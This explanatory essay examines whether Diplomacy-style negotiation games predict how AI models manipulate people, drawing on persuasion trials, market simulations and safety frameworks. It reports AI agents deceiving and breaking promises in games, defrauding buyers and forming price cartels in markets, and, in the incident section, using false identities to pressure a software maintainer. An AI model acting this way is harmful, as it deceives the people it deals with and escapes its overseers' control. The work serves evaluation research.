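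Their own data give some support to the second point. They also had Gemini talk to language models that played the participants, and manipulative cues appeared in 64.5% of steered replies and 22.3% of unsteered ones, both more than double the rates with real people. Part of that increase may come from the prompts, since the researchers could make the model more adversarial when no real person was involved. But the steered version still used far more cues than the unsteered one, so tests among AI agents may show which of two models or prompts is more manipulative even when they get the actual rates wrong. Two prompts for one model are too little evidence to rely on, though.

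The best reply to the objection is that a one-to-one chat has no coalitions and no agenda, so the model can't turn a participant against an ally, tell two people different stories or choose the order of votes. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their method only partly covers the manipulation of groups. A model could therefore look harmless in all nine studies and still be good at dividing a committee.

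The trial could therefore test whether a model that plants false beliefs in Diplomacy also plants them in people. It is not a suitable criterion for scores on agenda control or setting allies against one another, which need a criterion involving groups of people. The games that mixed people with Cicero, and those in *Cooperate to Compete*, do have human targets, but those people were playing a game in which they expected to be deceived.

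### How AI out-persuades experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

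AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did, 5.9 further than professional canvassers, 5.6 further than the best performers in a persuasion tournament and 4.6 further than elite debaters. In a separate experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7 pence.

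The AI models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they give. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the debaters' message length and speed, they made about 12, and their lead over debaters with extra coaching disappeared. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of the claims were false.

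That last finding agrees with the Diplomacy games of Peskov and colleagues, in which recipients suspected only a fifth of the lies they received. But none of the game scores described so far counts factual claims. Games may also give an agent less chance to use this advantage, because they often limit the number of messages, and because AI opponents can process a long message as quickly as a short one. A low influence score among AI agents might therefore underestimate how much a model can influence people who can't check 37 claims in 15 minutes.

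Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The effect on donations was no longer detectable. A message in Diplomacy only has to work until the recipient submits orders, so a game score can at best predict the immediate effect.

### Opinions or actions?

Researchers must also choose opinions or actions as the criterion, and the choice can change the result. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask people to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

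The first experiment had 15 combinations of model and conversation type. The combinations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With only 15 combinations, the 95% interval is wide, from about −0.5 to 0.5. The second experiment's comparison of strategies is more informative, because giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst of eight ways to get them to sign.

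The same choice between measuring opinions and measuring actions arises in Diplomacy. Duffy and colleagues measured whether hostile powers improved their ratings of Turkey, which resembles a change of opinion, while the measure in the games with Cicero was changed orders, which are actions. A validation study that compared the ratings with petition signatures might therefore find no relationship even if both measures worked as intended.

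### What a game built from real negotiation data keeps

Researchers can also make game scores more relevant by making the games more like real talks. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) bases its games on position papers that people wrote while playing the parts of countries in a climate negotiation exercise, so the data come from a realistic role play rather than from diplomacy. GPT-5.2 turned the papers into games by extracting what each party wanted, what it wanted to avoid and which actions it could promise.

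The resulting games are much larger than most of those described so far, with 22 parties, 45 goals and about 200 rounds. According to Benac and colleagues, who also interviewed humanitarian negotiators, agreements in real talks usually grow out of many deals between two or a few parties, so it matters whom a party approaches first and what it commits to early. The games keep this important feature, and Diplomacy partly shares it through its private channels.

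The benchmark leaves out most of what a study of manipulation needs. All parties know one another's preferences, so they have no private interests to hide. They exchange offers but no free-form messages. Every commitment is binding, so no one can break a promise. The players were planning and learning programs rather than language models.

The benchmark does include one kind of trap that requires no lie. Suppose a joint project is worth 30 points each to Brazil and Norway. Brazil offers to join only if Norway also makes a concession that is worth 10 points to Brazil and costs Norway 25. Norway would gain 5 points by accepting. It could gain 30 by refusing and agreeing to the project alone later, since Brazil wants the project as well. (The countries are added here for illustration, but the point values are the paper's.)

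In artificial games with strongly opposed interests and mostly harmful goals, players that considered only their immediate gains ended up 5.7 points better off in total than without negotiation. After the researchers added such traps, these players ended up 12.8 points worse off. More cautious players' gains fell only slightly, from 12.4 points to 11.6. Researchers could give a language model Brazil's role and count how often it offers such bundles and how often others accept them. This would measure how well the model exploits short-sighted partners, although it is debatable whether the offer counts as manipulation when the players have full information.

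The benchmark also doesn't provide real results to test the measures against. Benac and colleagues compared their programs with a baseline in which nobody negotiates, rather than with the agreements that people reached in the exercise. Only a comparison with real results would show that a game taken from real documents predicts them better than Diplomacy does, even though it may look more realistic.

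### Agents in simulated markets

Agents that buy, sell and set prices are closer to commercial use than agents that play Diplomacy. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), GPT-5.1 played both buyers and sellers of services whose value only the seller can judge, as with many car repairs. When the same agents traded repeatedly, sellers defrauded buyers on a large scale. They got away with it because the buyers seemed to look mostly at prices. Prompting the sellers to care about others reduced the dishonesty.

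*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) summarises earlier research in which market agents became less honest once honesty cost them money. Honesty also reduces payoffs in most negotiation games, so a model that breaks promises for gain in those games might be expected to cheat in markets too. But no one seems to have run the same models in both settings and compared their rankings.

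Results also differ between simulated markets. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) describes an earlier simulation of competing vending businesses in which leading models effectively formed price cartels. In its own simulated marketplace, agents undercut each other until they were selling below cost. A Diplomacy score that predicted behaviour in one of these markets could easily fail to predict it in the other.

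Outcomes can mislead here as well. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that high prices alone don't prove collusion, because collusion depends on how the agents would react to a rival. Suppose two sellers each earn $10 a day at a high price. One could earn $16 by undercutting the other for a day, but if the other then cut its price too, both would earn $6 a day from then on. The threat of that response may keep prices high, or the sellers may never have considered a lower price. Researchers can find out by making one seller cut its price and watching how the other responds, much as they change one message when replaying a Diplomacy game.

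Most of these markets are themselves simple games. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) points out that many have only two agents and a fixed procedure. If Diplomacy scores agreed with fraud rates in a simulated market, this would be evidence that the two tests measure something similar, but weaker evidence of how the agents would treat paying customers.

### Would a game have predicted a real incident?

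The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes how an agent used false identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept a harmful change, but the maintainer refused.

No game score could have predicted this directly, because no negotiation-game study described here seems to have tested the model involved. Even if one had, its score probably would not have helped. In Diplomacy and the committee games, an agent has opponents from the start, knows that they want different things, and usually has permission to bluff. The agent in the incident had a technical task, and nobody had asked it to negotiate or deceive. Its behaviour is closer to what Zaman and colleagues measured when their prompts neither allowed nor forbade manipulation.

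The games also leave out the tactic itself, because each player has one seat and one name and can't invent a second player who supports its proposal. *Agent Bazaar* comes closer, because it studies a single agent that runs several fake sellers at once. Researchers could let one party in a committee game open extra accounts, then measure how often it does so and how many votes it gains.

Even a game with all these features would be hard to validate against incidents. Serious incidents are rare, and a widely used model has more chances to cause one than a little-used one. AISI also cautions that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agent understood that its actions were real. A better criterion would be the rate of deceptive acts when many models attempt the same long task in a closed environment with simulated colleagues. This would still be a test, but it wouldn't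 be presented to the models as a game about outwitting others.

### What developers and regulators use

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for harmful manipulation. The company's evidence on Gemini 3 Pro comes from trials of one-to-one chats with people. Akbulut and colleagues say their paper gives the methods behind results the company had already released in the model's documentation and its report under the framework.

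According to Akbulut and colleagues, Europe's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice shares the AI Act's focus on harmful outcomes. Game scores don't fit a definition based on such outcomes well, because losing territory in Diplomacy causes no one significant harm. Human trials don't fully fit it either, because researchers can't ethically cause significant harm and use small sums of money instead.

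None of these frameworks appears to rely on multi-party games. This is reasonable while the games lack criterion validity, particularly because applying a threshold requires a developer to know whether a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards, not just how it ranks against others. The doubled cue rates with simulated participants show how inaccurate estimates of that absolute level can be. But without multi-party games, the evidence on Gemini 3 Pro covers none of the tactics that need a third party.

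### A study that could settle the question

A convincing test would run the same models in games and in groups of people. The following design is a proposal.

Three people and an AI agent have to choose between two options, such as two ways to spend a small real budget. One option is better overall, and the researchers divide the facts among the four participants as in a hidden profile. They secretly tell the agent to favour one option, chosen at random, and let everyone send both public and private messages. If the agent has no influence, the group will choose the agent's assigned option half the time.

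The researchers would first score the models in games, then publish their predictions before recruiting participants. Each game measure needs its own counterpart outside the games, because a single total would mix different behaviours.

| Measure in the game | Outcome it should predict in groups of people |
|---|---|
| Broken promises, as a share of promises | Share of promises to people that the agent breaks |
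| Orders changed by a message, compared with replay | How far above 50% the agent's option is chosen |
| Agenda score | Extra success when the agent, rather than chance, sets the order of discussion |
| Slant in the facts it shares | Slant in the facts it tells each person |
| Fall in two players' ratings of each other | Fall in two people's trust in each other, compared with groups where the agent has no favourite |

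To distinguish manipulation from good arguments, the researchers should look separately at groups where the agent's option was the worse one and check whether the agent lied or withheld decisive facts.

The study would have to be large. Suppose the true correlation between game influence and success with people is 0.6, and models' success rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With 400 group decisions per model, measurement error would reduce the observed correlation to about 0.54, and the study would need about 25 models, or 10,000 decisions, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If each group made three decisions, that would take about 10,000 people, roughly as many as Akbulut and colleagues recruited. With only 100 decisions per model, the study would need about 40 models. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they assume that the game scores contain no error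 and that decisions by the same group are independent. Models from the same developer may also behave alike, so 25 models may provide less evidence than 25 independent ones would.

The game scores should also predict success with groups better than measures that are easier to obtain, such as a model's general ability or its record in one-to-one chats. If either predicted it equally well, there would be little reason to run Diplomacy games for this purpose. The published plan should therefore state how much better the game scores have to do and what result would count as a failure.

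The same models should then attempt the long task with simulated colleagues, where no one mentions negotiation. A game score might predict how well a model sways a committee when asked to, but not whether it would deceive a colleague without being asked. Developers would need to know both before using the score to decide on safeguards.
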